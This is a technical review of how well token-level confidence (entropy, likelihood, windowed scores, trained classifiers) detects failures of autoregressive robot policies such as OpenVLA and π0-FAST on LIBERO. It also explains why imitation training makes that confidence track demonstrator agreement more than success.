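# Confident failures in autoregressive robot policies and their causes

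## How a robot policy chooses action tokens, and what its confidence means

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. It serves as the robot's policy, the rule that chooses the next action from what the robot observes. Some VLAs, called autoregressive policies, build a movement the way a language model builds a sentence. They generate a sequence of discrete symbols, called action tokens, in which each token depends on those before it. The network already computes a probability for every token it could emit, so an operator might be able to treat low probability on the chosen tokens as a warning of trouble and have the robot stop and wait for help.

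The signal doesn't help when the robot fails while the probabilities stay high. A gripper might close beside the cup, or carry the wrong cup to the sink, with probabilities just like those of a successful attempt. These are confident failures, and knowing exactly how the policy produces its probabilities helps in recognising them.

### One control step of OpenVLA

Much of the research on token confidence uses OpenVLA, an open-source policy with 7 billion parameters. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes how its developers further trained a vision-language model, built on the language model Llama 2, on 970,000 demonstrations, which are recordings of real robots performing tasks.

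For example, a robot policy might receive the instruction "put the carrot in the bowl" and one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two image encoders turn patches of the image into vectors, and a small network converts these into a form that the language model accepts. The instruction follows as ordinary text. The model then outputs seven tokens, which *SCALE* (2026) lists in order as the hand's displacement along x, y and z, its rotation (roll, pitch and yaw), and the state of the gripper.

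Each token stands for one of 256 bins of equal width. For each dimension, the developers made these bins by dividing up the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions. If that range ran from 2.56 cm left to 2.56 cm right, one bin would cover 0.2 mm. Llama's vocabulary had no room for 256 new tokens, so the developers overwrote its 256 least used ones.

The tokens come out one after another. Write $o$ for the image and instruction and $u_1,\dots,u_7$ for the tokens. The probability of the whole movement is then a product, the same factorisation that *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives for token-based VLAs in general:

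$$p(u_1,\dots,u_7 \mid o)=\prod_{d=1}^{7} p(u_d \mid u_1,\dots,u_{d-1},\,o)$$

At each position the policy picks the most probable token and appends it to the input before predicting the next token. Software converts the seven bin numbers back into displacements, the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card.

The policy has no memory of earlier cycles. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) sets the history length to one, so the policy receives only the current image and the instruction at each step. If the gripper has just missed the carrot, the miss can affect the next decision only through what the current image shows.

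### Three numbers from one distribution

Let $p_{d}(k)$ be the probability of bin $k$ for token $d$, given the tokens already chosen. The selected-token probability is the largest of these values:

$$c_d=\max_k p_d(k)$$

The negative log-likelihood of the chosen token carries the same information on another scale. It is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0:

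$$\ell_d=-\ln c_d$$

Entropy uses the whole distribution and measures how widely the policy spreads its probability:

$$H_d=-\sum_k p_d(k)\,\ln p_d(k)$$

Four bins are enough to see how they behave.

| Distribution over four bins | Selected-token probability | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp: 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Flat: 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 1.38 |

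In the sharp case, the favoured bin contributes 0.91 × 0.094 to the entropy and the other three contribute 0.03 × 3.507 each, for a total of about 0.40. The entropy in the flat case is close to the maximum for four bins, which is ln 4, or 1.39. With OpenVLA's 256 bins, the maximum is 5.55.

Entropy does not depend on where the bins lie. If a policy puts a probability of 0.5 on each of two bins, the entropy is 0.69 whether the bins are neighbours or far apart. The uncertainty hardly matters when the bins are neighbours, because the two candidate movements differ by a fraction of a millimetre, but if one bin means left and the other right, the choice determines which way the robot moves.

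Each step has seven tokens, so measuring confidence in a step requires combining their individual scores. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the probabilities of the selected tokens, and "token confidence" usually means something close to that. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, tries both the maximum and the mean over tokens, for negative log-likelihood and for entropy. The choice matters because an average can hide one low probability. Six tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.30 average 0.86, even though the 0.30 token may be the one that closes the gripper.

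Averaging token probabilities can also hide uncertainty about an early choice, because each later token is conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, so that the first token gets a probability of 0.5. Once the policy has chosen left, the other six tokens may each get 0.99. The average across all seven is then 0.92.

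None of these numbers is a probability that the task will succeed. Training rewards the policy for giving high probability to the demonstrated action (the imitation loss) and doesn't consider whether an attempt succeeds. Zollo and Zemel acknowledge this and use token confidence as a stand-in for the chance of success, because they reason that a policy in familiar situations tends both to give its tokens high probability and to succeed. They then test whether the stand-in is calibrated, meaning that attempts with a confidence of 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time.

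Success also depends on factors that the action tokens don't capture, such as how quickly the model produces them. The OpenVLA developers ran a compressed 8-bit version of their model on a slower graphics card, where it ran at 1.2 steps a second on a robot with a controller designed for 5. Success over eight tasks fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. The compressed model predicted tokens on recorded data about as accurately as the original, so the developers attributed the drop to the delay.

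### Policies with other tokens, and policies with none

Encoding actions as one token per dimension and time step works badly for fast, dexterous movement. At fifty steps a second, each token is almost a copy of the one before, and Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found in *FAST* that policies trained this way can settle into copying the previous token. To avoid this, they compress each chunk of future actions. They express each dimension as a sum of slow and fast oscillations (a discrete cosine transform, as in JPEG images), round the coefficients so that most become zero, and pack the result into tokens with byte-pair encoding, as language models do for text. The slow components, which fix the overall shape of the movement, come first. The policy π0-FAST uses these tokens.

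*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) points out that the number of π0-FAST tokens varies from chunk to chunk and that no token corresponds to a single action. A low probability on the fourth token therefore can't be attributed to the gripper or to a particular moment. MolmoAct uses several tokens for each dimension, while UniVLA outputs codes for latent actions, which a separate decoder turns into movement. Zollo and Zemel average the selected-token probabilities for all these policies, but an average of 0.9 means something different for each.

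Flow-matching policies have no such probabilities to average. During training, a demonstrated action chunk $a$ is mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$, as $a_t=t\,\varepsilon+(1-t)\,a$, and the network learns the direction from noise to action. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the learned direction to $t=0$, producing a list of real numbers without ranking a set of options. *SAFE* therefore reports token scores for OpenVLA and π0-FAST but not for π0, the flow-matching sibling of π0-FAST. One can run a flow-matching policy ten times from different noise and measure how much the movements disagree, as *SAFE* also does. Agreement among the movements is not token confidence, though, even when the policy repeats the same wrong movement all ten times.

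Despite the shared name, OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, generates a whole chunk of actions in one pass. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), it therefore no longer explicitly models the joint distribution over tokens. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes an OFT design in which a regression head replaces the tokens.

By late 2026, token-based policies are the minority. Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) write in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* that most current VLAs generate continuous actions by flow matching or a related method, diffusion. MolmoAct's successor, described in *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), keeps a FAST-style tokenizer but adds a flow-matching module that produces continuous movements, so results on the first MolmoAct's token confidence do not automatically apply to it. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers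 in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) uses an action tokenizer in a flow-based policy, but takes the tokenizer's values before the rounding step that would turn them into tokens.

Research on autoregressive policies continues, though. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026) uses OpenVLA in a study on a real UR5 arm, and *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (June 2026) uses π0-FAST. *ActionPiece* (2026) reviews newer tokenizers (FASTer, OAT, ActionCodec, X-Tokenizer) and adds another, and *M2Tok* (2026) keeps the purely autoregressive interface in order to inherit the training methods of language models. Yi and colleagues also give a reason to expect wider use of action tokens. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, their best token policy succeeded in 53.9% of attempts and the matching continuous-flow policy in 52.7%. That token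 policy is not autoregressive, however, because it refines all its tokens together over several rounds. These papers are evidence of use in laboratories and don't establish how many working robots run on action tokens.

### What counts as a confident failure

No fixed threshold defines "high" token confidence. Yi and colleagues took a policy that predicts all its tokens in a single pass and reshaped its probabilities with a technique called classifier-free guidance, without changing the network's weights. Its RoboCasa success rate rose from 27.1% to 49.2%. Confidence also varies between tasks and between stages of the same task. Zollo and Zemel followed a token-based policy as it put a wine bottle on a rack, and in one successful attempt its confidence near the end would have been alarmingly low earlier on.

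A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to success or the time limit. A failed rollout's token confidence has to be compared with that of successful rollouts of the same task, by the same policy, at the same stage. The rollout is a confident failure if its confidence stays within the range of the successful rollouts at every stage.

"Stays within the range" needs a careful definition, since a rollout has hundreds of steps and confidence will dip occasionally even in a good one. *SAFE* takes any risk score that changes over time and uses successful rollouts to compute a time-varying upper limit $\mu_t+h_t$, a mean plus a margin. If a new successful rollout resembles those used for calibration, its score is guaranteed to stay below the limit at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, at most one success in ten crosses the limit. *SAFE* raises an alarm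 when a rollout crosses it. The same method can identify confident failures if we use one minus the token confidence as the risk score, calibrate the limit on successes at one task, and look for failed rollouts that never cross it.

A failure in which entropy rises briefly belongs in a different category from one in which it stays low, even though its average may also be low. Suppose a rollout has 200 steps, with an entropy of 0.5 at 190 of them and 3.0 at the ten consecutive steps where the gripper slips. The mean is only 0.63. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the averaging trap in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*. They replace the overall mean with the highest mean in any short window, which would be 3.0 here for a ten-step window. They also observe that successful OpenVLA rollouts contain harmless spikes, so a rise is a sign of failure only if it exceeds what is seen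 at the same stage of successful rollouts.

Matching stages between successful and failed rollouts is difficult because their lengths differ. A successful rollout ends when the task is done, while a failed one typically runs until the time limit, so the halfway point of a failure comes later than that of a success. Matching by phases such as approach, grasp and carry would work better than matching by percentage of the rollout completed, but someone has to label the phases. The timing of high confidence also matters. Zollo and Zemel note that a policy can give high probability to its next movement after the task has become impossible. This is less serious than high confidence at the moment of the mistake, when a monitor could still have prevented it.

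A video of a robot picking up the wrong cup shows that the robot failed, but not how confident its policy was. Measuring that confidence requires a record of the token probabilities.

### LIBERO and AUROC

Most measurements of token confidence come from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated benchmark of household manipulation with 130 tasks and 50 human demonstrations of each. Three of its suites have ten tasks each and vary one thing at a time. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must always put a bowl on a plate, but the scene contains two identical bowls that differ only in position. In LIBERO-Object, each task has a different object to pick up and place. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout fixed and changes what the robot has to do. The remaining 100 tasks mix these kinds of variation, and the ten long ones among them form LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long.

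The simulator marks a rollout as successful when a list of conditions holds, such as the bowl being on the plate, but it does not record why a rollout failed. If the gripper takes the wrong bowl, the rollout gets the same label as if it had dropped the right one. Researchers who use only these labels therefore cannot tell which kind of failure the token probabilities missed.

To measure how well a score separates failures from successes, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Take mean entropy as the risk score, with three failures at 1.9, 1.4 and 0.6 and three successes at 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5. That makes nine pairs. The first failure scores above all three successes, the second above two of them and the third above one, so six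 pairs out of nine are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that failures tend to have lower entropy than successes. (Some papers multiply by 100.)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare policies whose probabilities run on different scales. But it summarizes a whole set of rollouts, so the same value can describe different patterns of failure. An AUROC of 0.5 could mean that the scores don't distinguish any of the failures from successes. It could also mean that half the failures score above every success and the other half score below every success. A monitor would then catch the first half without false alarms and miss the second half.

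## How well token confidence separates failures from successes

Token confidence barely separates failed attempts from successful ones for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the setting where researchers have measured it most often. It separates them better on shorter tasks and sometimes with π0-FAST. The size of the improvement depends on how researchers combine the scores over time and how much of each rollout they include.

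### Four token scores on LIBERO-10

The *SAFE* team took released versions of OpenVLA and π0-FAST, both fine-tuned on LIBERO, and ran each of them 50 times on each of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of attempts and π0-FAST in 60.2%. At every step the team computed the four token scores in the table below. A rollout's score was the highest value it had reached so far. The team also tried summing each score over time, and kept whichever version did better on a set of "seen" tasks. They repeated the procedure with three different choices of seven seen and three unseen tasks, and obtained these AUROCs:

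| Risk score | OpenVLA, seen | OpenVLA, unseen | π0-FAST, seen | π0-FAST, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood, highest token | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Negative log-likelihood, mean | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Entropy, highest token | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Entropy, mean | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Token scores need no training, so the gap between seen and unseen tasks mostly reflects which tasks fell into which group. With only about 140 test rollouts in a seen group, an uninformative score would often come out 0.05 above or below 0.5 by chance, so the OpenVLA figures are compatible with guessing. The 0.69 for π0-FAST looks like a real signal, although the same score reached only 0.61 on the seen tasks.

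*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the same four kinds of score for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and also found that they barely separated failures from successes. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was between 0.49 and 0.53, and a score that carries no information gets 0.5.

Only failed rollouts run to the time limit, so a detector could score perfectly just by counting steps. To prevent this, *SAFE* uses the length of each task's shortest rollout as a cut-off and ignores everything after it in the other rollouts. The comparison is fair but strict, because a robot that will drop a pot late in the task may not have dropped it by then. That could explain part of the poor result, but probably not all of it, since a detector trained on OpenVLA's hidden features (the network's internal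 activations) reached about 0.73 with the same cut-off.

The token distributions also seem to contain information that these four scores don't capture. The team drew ten actions from OpenVLA at each step and measured their variance, which gave an AUROC of 0.63 on seen tasks and 0.65 on unseen ones. Unlike entropy, variance depends on how far apart the candidate movements are. When the team grouped the ten actions into clusters and took the entropy of the cluster labels, which ignores distance, OpenVLA's AUROC fell back to 0.50 and 0.51. Distance doesn't matter in the same way for π0-FAST, where cluster entropy did slightly better than variance (about 0.80 against 0.76). Drawing ten actions from π0-FAST took 2.2 times as long as drawing one.

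### Averages, peaks and windows

Tang and colleagues used whole rollouts from the four LIBERO suites that researchers usually test. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on each suite, tuned their methods on half of the rollouts and tested them on the other half. Their baseline averages the entropy over all seven tokens and all steps.

| Suite | Success rate | Mean entropy | Highest 70-step window | Window with oscillation weights | All weights tuned |
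|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79.6% | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.936 |
| Goal | 76.2% | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.811 |
| Object | 68.0% | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.793 |
| LIBERO-10 | 54.2% | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.738 | 0.838 |

So the same score for the same policy can give a useful warning of failure on one suite and none on another. Some of the 0.845 on Spatial may also reflect differences between tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 94% of attempts to pick up the bowl on the cookie box but only 50% with the bowl on the ramekin. If entropy is higher throughout the harder task, it will rank failures above successes when rollouts from all ten tasks are pooled, even if it can't tell a failed attempt at the ramekin task from a successful one. Tang and colleagues don't report AUROC for single tasks, which would help test this explanation.

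The AUROC of 0.468 on LIBERO-10 may also come from a mixture of visibly uncertain failures and confident ones. A threshold on mean entropy classified 62.2% of the test rollouts correctly, while always predicting success would have been right about 54% of the time. A threshold that caught 23% of failures and stopped 5% of successes would produce that accuracy. For the AUROC to stay below 0.5, most of the remaining failures would then need lower entropy than the successes. Such a mixture would produce this pattern, but with only 250 test rollouts, luck could account for some of it.

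Tang and colleagues attribute the weak baseline to the averaging trap, in which a long stretch of low entropy hides a short rise around the mistake. In support of this, replacing the overall mean with the highest 70-step mean raised the AUROC on every suite, by 0.23 on LIBERO-10. However, the highest single step, the mean of the top 5%, and a smooth approximation to the maximum (log-sum-exp) all did consistently worse than the overall mean, because successful rollouts contain harmless spikes. On LIBERO-10 the AUROC climbed as the window grew from 10 to 50 steps and then stayed level up to 90 steps, which the paper equates with 2.5 to 4.5 seconds. A few seconds of raised entropy, roughly the length of a grasp or a placement, seems to distinguish failures from successes.

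The last two columns of the table add information from outside the token probabilities. The oscillation weights depend on whether a commanded movement has changed direction since the previous step. For dimension $d$ at step $t$, the weighted entropy is

$$\tilde H_{t,d}=\begin{cases}\alpha\,H_{t,d} & \text{if the direction changed}\\(1-\alpha)\,H_{t,d} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, entropy during shaking counts nine times as much as entropy during steady movement. The tuned version also sets the window length, $\alpha$ and a separate weight for each of the seven dimensions by searching for the values with the highest AUROC on the tuning half.

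The rationale for $\alpha$ is that shaking often precedes failure, but the tuned values fit this on only two suites. Tuning set $\alpha$ to 0.95 for Spatial and LIBERO-10 but to 0.05 for Object and Goal, where entropy during steady movement therefore counts 19 times as much as entropy during shaking. The tuned gripper weight is the maximum allowed on all four suites, which makes sense if many failures happen as the robot closes or opens its hand. The weights don't apply to π0-FAST, whose token probabilities do not match individual action dimensions, as *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) also notes.

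To check for overfitting, Tang and colleagues tuned everything on Spatial and applied the result to the other suites, where the AUROC was 0.780 on Object, 0.819 on Goal and 0.715 on LIBERO-10. The Object and Goal scores are about as good as those from tuning on each suite itself. But the LIBERO-10 score is barely above the 0.699 from the window alone, so reaching 0.838 there required labelled failures from the same ten tasks.

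### More steps, more chances for a peak

Windows may also help because failed rollouts last longer than successful ones. A longer rollout contains more windows, so the highest value among them tends to be higher.

Suppose that entropy has nothing to do with failure. A successful rollout has room for four separate windows and a failed one for eight, and all twelve values come from the same distribution. The highest of the twelve is equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the failed rollout with probability 8/12. In general, with $n_f$ windows in a failure and $n_s$ in a success,

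$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{n_f}{n_f+n_s}$$

The example gives 0.67 for a score without any information about failure, which is close to the 0.699 that Tang and colleagues report for LIBERO-10. They describe no correction for rollout length. Length may have inflated their result, but this is an inference, and one of their findings suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. A maximum over single steps should benefit from extra length in the same way, yet it did worse than the mean. Real windows also overlap and depend on what the robot is doing, so the formula only shows how large the effect could be. Applying the *SAFE* cut-off to the window scores would show how much of the gain comes from length.

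Rollout length alone can help separate failures from successes. *VLA-Scope* (2026), a study of failure prediction, includes 1,400 rollouts, of which 751 succeeded and 649 failed. All of them were still running after 60 steps, but after 120 steps only the failures and 226 of the successes were. An alarm based only on the step count, which went off in any rollout unfinished at step 120, would catch every failure but also stop 30% of the successes.

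The same problem has turned up in language models. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares alarms on text generation. A rule that only checks whether a response has hit the maximum length reaches an AUROC of 1.0 but gives no early warning, so its early-warning score is 0. Entropy averaged over windows reaches an AUROC of 0.98 or more, but its early-warning scores are between 0.04 and 0.13. These are not robot results, but they show that an alarm can have a high AUROC over complete sequences and still come too late to be useful.

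### Confidence over the course of a rollout

Zollo and Zemel measured confidence as the mean probability OpenVLA assigned to its selected tokens at the first step, before the robot moved, and compared it with the outcome. They divided the 500 rollouts of each suite into 12 equal groups by confidence. Within groups, confidence and success rate differed by an average of 0.381 on LIBERO-10 and 0.088 on Spatial. If confidence exceeded the success rate in every group, its mean was about 0.91 on LIBERO-10, where 53% of attempts succeeded, and 0.92 on Spatial, where 83% did.

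Their other figures make it possible to estimate whether the more confident rollouts at least succeeded more often. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. It splits approximately into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}\approx p(1-p)+E^2-D$$

Here $p$ is the success rate, $E$ is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and success rate across the groups, and $D$ is the variance of the success rate between groups. For LIBERO-10, Zollo and Zemel report a Brier score of 0.398 and $E=0.390$, so $D\approx0.249+0.152-0.398=0.003$. With perfect separation, $D$ would be 0.249. The same calculation gives $D\approx0.004$ for Spatial. Chance could produce values this small, which suggests that first-step confidence gives almost no information about which attempts will fail, even on the suite where mean entropy over the whole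 rollout works well.

Confidence becomes more informative once the robot is moving. Zollo and Zemel tested full-precision and 8-bit versions of OpenVLA on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, measuring confidence at 100 evenly spaced points in each rollout. The gap in average confidence between successes and failures tended to be widest about halfway through and closed again near the end. Calibration also improved until about the midpoint, then levelled off or got worse. They attribute the late decline to failed attempts in which the policy's confidence in its next movement stays high after success has become impossible.

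A monitor can't wait for the midpoint, because nobody knows how long a rollout will be until it is over. The two averages may also cover different stages of the task, since failed rollouts last longer than successful ones. The analysis left out LIBERO-10, so it doesn't show whether confidence also becomes useful halfway through the long tasks.

Zollo and Zemel also averaged confidence over all the steps so far. This average separated successes from failures better as the rollout went on, consistent with the high AUROC that Tang and colleagues found for mean entropy on Spatial. But the averages clustered at high values. Near the end of the Spatial rollouts, almost every attempt in the least confident group failed, even though the group's average confidence was high. An operator could still use this score to rank attempts by risk.

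In individual attempts, a drop in confidence can be a useful warning or a false alarm. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before the robot touched the bottle, and stayed low after the robot knocked it over. An alarm set to go off when confidence fell into the lowest tenth of values for that stage could have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. In another attempt, confidence fell low enough during the grasp to set off the same kind of alarm, but the robot succeeded.

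### A network that learns to read token uncertainty

The scores above all reduce the token probabilities to one number by a fixed rule. Karli and colleagues instead trained a small network on them, and their results are the best evidence so far that token probabilities can give a usable warning of failure. Their system, INSIGHT, monitors π0-FAST. For each token in a chunk, it records the entropy, the negative log-likelihood and two other uncertainty measures computed from the raw outputs that the policy converts into probabilities. A transformer with about 300,000 parameters takes this sequence as input and predicts whether the robot needs help.

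The researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST for a real robot arm in a toy kitchen and recorded 160 rollouts of four tasks, such as lifting a carrot and putting corn in a pot. An annotator marked a step as needing help if the proposed action didn't contribute to the task. The researchers compared INSIGHT with a single threshold on entropy, using ten splits of the data.

INSIGHT classified 88.7% of steps correctly, compared with 48.4% for the entropy threshold. The F1 score, which combines the share of steps needing help that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are justified, was 0.782 for INSIGHT and 0.450 for the threshold. These and the other reported figures imply that about 27% of steps needed help. INSIGHT caught 78% of those steps and raised false alarms on roughly 7% of the rest, while the threshold caught 82% but raised false alarms on roughly 64%.

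The threshold's accuracy is low partly because Karli and colleagues set it to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help, which meant accepting many false alarms. A threshold set from the outcomes of whole rollouts raised fewer alarms. It flagged 3% of steps in successful rollouts and 12% in failed ones, so entropy alone does carry some information about π0-FAST's failures. INSIGHT flagged 5% and 47%, respectively.

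Much of the advantage disappeared in 469 further rollouts with new object positions and some unfamiliar objects. INSIGHT's accuracy fell to 68.6%, and it caught only 43% of the steps that needed help. Its F1 score, 0.532, was slightly below the threshold's 0.562. Adding these rollouts to the training data brought INSIGHT's accuracy back up to 80.2% and its F1 score to 0.731.

Karli and colleagues also tested INSIGHT on 500 simulated LIBERO-10 rollouts from a different fine-tuned copy of π0-FAST, scoring only whether it correctly predicted the outcome of each whole rollout. A version trained on all the real-robot data got 82.0% right, and one trained on the simulated rollouts got 93.6%. Both results are far better than the token scores in *SAFE* suggest for the same kind of policy on the same suite, but the two tests differ in more than the method. INSIGHT could use complete rollouts, including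 everything after the mistake, and a single flagged step could mark a whole rollout as a failure, so longer rollouts again had more chances to be marked. According to *SAFE*, π0-FAST's typical failure on LIBERO is also easy to notice, because its actions become unstable and the arm moves out of view.

INSIGHT shows that a trained classifier can find patterns in the token probabilities that an average or a threshold misses. The paper doesn't show the same for OpenVLA, and the classifier needs examples of failures to learn from.

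### What a 10% false-alarm limit catches

*SAFE* uses conformal prediction to calibrate its alarm limit on successful rollouts, so the guarantee covers only successes. The number of failures that cross the limit depends on how their scores differ from those of successes.

If token confidence has the same distribution in failures as in successes, both cross the alarm limit equally often, and an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate catches about 10% of failures. In 100 attempts by OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, with 54 successes and 46 failures, the alarm would stop about five of each, and the other 41 failures would run on without a warning. An attempt that set off the alarm would have had a 46% chance of failing, the same as any other attempt.

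Choosing another limit doesn't help. If the alarm stops a share $\alpha$ of both groups, its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{\alpha+(1-\alpha)}{2}=0.5$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. Allowing 50% false alarms would catch half the failures, but a coin toss would do the same. Park and colleagues found balanced accuracies very close to this for all four of OpenVLA's token scores.

Even a score with a fairly high AUROC can miss many failures when false alarms are kept rare. If the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, an alarm that goes off in 10% of successes catches about 28% of failures at an AUROC of 0.69. At 0.84, roughly the best result of Tang and colleagues on LIBERO-10, it catches about 55%. At 0.44 it catches 7%, less than the 10% a random alarm would catch. Real scores may not follow these curves. If some failures are obvious and others are confident,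 the alarm could catch nearly all of the obvious ones and almost none of the confident ones.

The false-alarm rate can also exceed its limit. The limit holds if new successes resemble those used for calibration, but *SAFE* calibrated on seen tasks and tested on unseen ones. Its own detector stayed close to the limit for OpenVLA on LIBERO but exceeded it in three of the five settings tested.

Setting the threshold to limit missed failures instead leads to more false alarms. With an uninformative score, an alarm set to catch 80% of the steps that need help also goes off on 80% of the steps that don't. The entropy threshold that Karli and colleagues used on π0-FAST did somewhat better on familiar scenes, where it caught 82% of the steps that needed help and gave false alarms on 64% of the others. On the rollouts with new positions and objects, it caught 75% and gave false alarms on roughly 69%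 of the other steps.

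## Why token likelihood measures fit to demonstrations

An autoregressive policy is trained to predict what a demonstrator would do next, which partly explains why it can assign high probability to an action even when the attempt can no longer succeed.

### What the imitation loss rewards

Each step of a demonstration pairs an observation $o$, meaning the image and the instruction, with the tokens $u_1,\dots,u_7$ of the movement that the demonstrator made. The imitation loss is the average negative log-likelihood of those tokens under the policy:

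$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,u)\sim D}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\ln p_\theta(u_d\mid u_1,\dots,u_{d-1},o)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $D$ for the set of demonstrations.

To find the minimum, hold the observation and the earlier tokens fixed. Suppose the demonstrators chose bin $k$ in a share $q(k)$ of such cases and the policy gives it probability $p(k)$. The expected loss at this token splits into two parts:

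$$-\sum_k q(k)\ln p(k)=-\sum_k q(k)\ln q(k)+\sum_k q(k)\ln\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, which training can't change. The second is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the demonstrators' frequencies. If 80% of demonstrators moved left and 20% right, a policy that gives "left" a probability of 0.80 has an expected loss of 0.50. A probability of 0.99 would raise the loss to 0.93, and 0.50 would raise it to 0.69.

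The same argument applies to all seven tokens, so at the optimum the probability of a whole movement equals how often demonstrators made it, given that image and instruction. Token confidence then measures how much the demonstrators agreed. A real network only approximates this because it rarely receives the same image twice and has to estimate the frequencies from similar images. The loss does not directly constrain the network's probabilities for an image unlike any in the demonstrations.

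An operator wants a different quantity, the probability that this particular policy will complete the task given everything that has happened up to step $t$:

$$V(h_t)=P(Y=1\mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, and $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Demonstrations can't supply this number, because every one of them ended in success. Imagine a lab that records all attempts and then keeps only the successful ones for training. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an attempt beginning with movement $u$ succeeds:

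$$P(Y=1\mid u,o)=P(u\mid o,Y=1)\,\frac{P(Y=1\mid o)}{P(u\mid o)}$$

Imitation learning estimates only the first factor on the right. The fraction depends on the failures that the lab discarded. Suppose the lab recorded 100 attempts in each of two scenes. In the easy scene, 90 succeeded, and 81 of those began to the left. In the hard scene, 10 succeeded, and 9 of those began to the left. After filtering, 90% of the remaining attempts in each scene begin to the left. A perfectly trained policy therefore gives "left" a probability of 0.9 in both scenes, although attempts succeed nine times as often in the easy one.

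### A full gripper and an empty one

The same thing can happen within a single task. Suppose a robot has to drop a block into a bin. In nearly all the demonstrations, once the gripper had closed and risen, the demonstrator moved it towards the bin, so the policy gives the "move to the bin" token a probability of 0.97. In one rollout the fingers miss the block, but the gripper still closes and rises. If the network relies mainly on the position of the gripper and on its being closed, the token again gets 0.97. The chance of success is 0.95 with the block in the gripper and 0 without it, provided the policy never goes back for the block. (These numbers are invented. Whether real networks respond to the missing block is a question for recorded missed grasps.)

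If the gripper is empty at this point in 30% of rollouts, 66.5% of rollouts (0.7 × 0.95) will succeed. An operator could recalibrate the policy by reading 0.97 as a 0.665 chance of success. That would be right on average but wrong for every rollout, since the true chance is 0 if the gripper is empty and 0.95 otherwise. No rule that uses only this token's probability can do better, because the probability is the same in both cases.

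Adding demonstrations of recovery would help the robot but wouldn't change what the probabilities mean. The policy might learn to give "go back down" a high probability when the gripper is empty. But those demonstrations would also all end in success, so the policy would still have no example of an action that led to failure.

Low confidence can be equally misleading. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues construct a two-step task. The first action decides the outcome, and the optimal policy always gets it right. The second action has no effect, so the policy picks between two options at random. Every attempt succeeds, yet the probability of the second action is 0.5. They suggest a robotic equivalent, in which demonstrators idly open and close an empty gripper while the arm travels. A policy that imitates them well will be uncertain about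 the gripper when its position doesn't matter.

### When familiar states link confidence to success

Zollo and Zemel's argument from familiar situations needs two separate links, one from familiarity to success and one from familiarity to confidence.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) states the first link as a formal premise. For two attempts at the same stage of the same instruction, it assumes that the one whose state occurs more often in successful executions is at least as likely to succeed as the other. The premise is plausible because the policy was trained on those states. During a grasp, for instance, demonstrations repeatedly show the gripper closing near the target and hardly ever far from it.

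Their method is for flow-matching policies and measures familiarity directly. They assign each step of the successful demonstrations a random string of +1s and −1s, then train a small network to predict that string from the policy's hidden features and the state of the arm. When a state occurs $n$ times, the best prediction is the average of its $n$ random strings, and the mean square of that average's entries is $1/n$ on average, so the output is close to zero for common states and large for rare ones. Because this score only ranks states, a second stage uses rollouts labelled as successes or failures to convert it into a probability of success.

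Huang, Gu and colleagues also distinguish familiarity from a sharp action prediction, and the second link can fail when the two differ. The network may extend a sharp prediction to a state that no demonstration covers, as with the empty gripper. It may also spread its probability widely in a very familiar state, because some demonstrators passed an obstacle on one side and some on the other.

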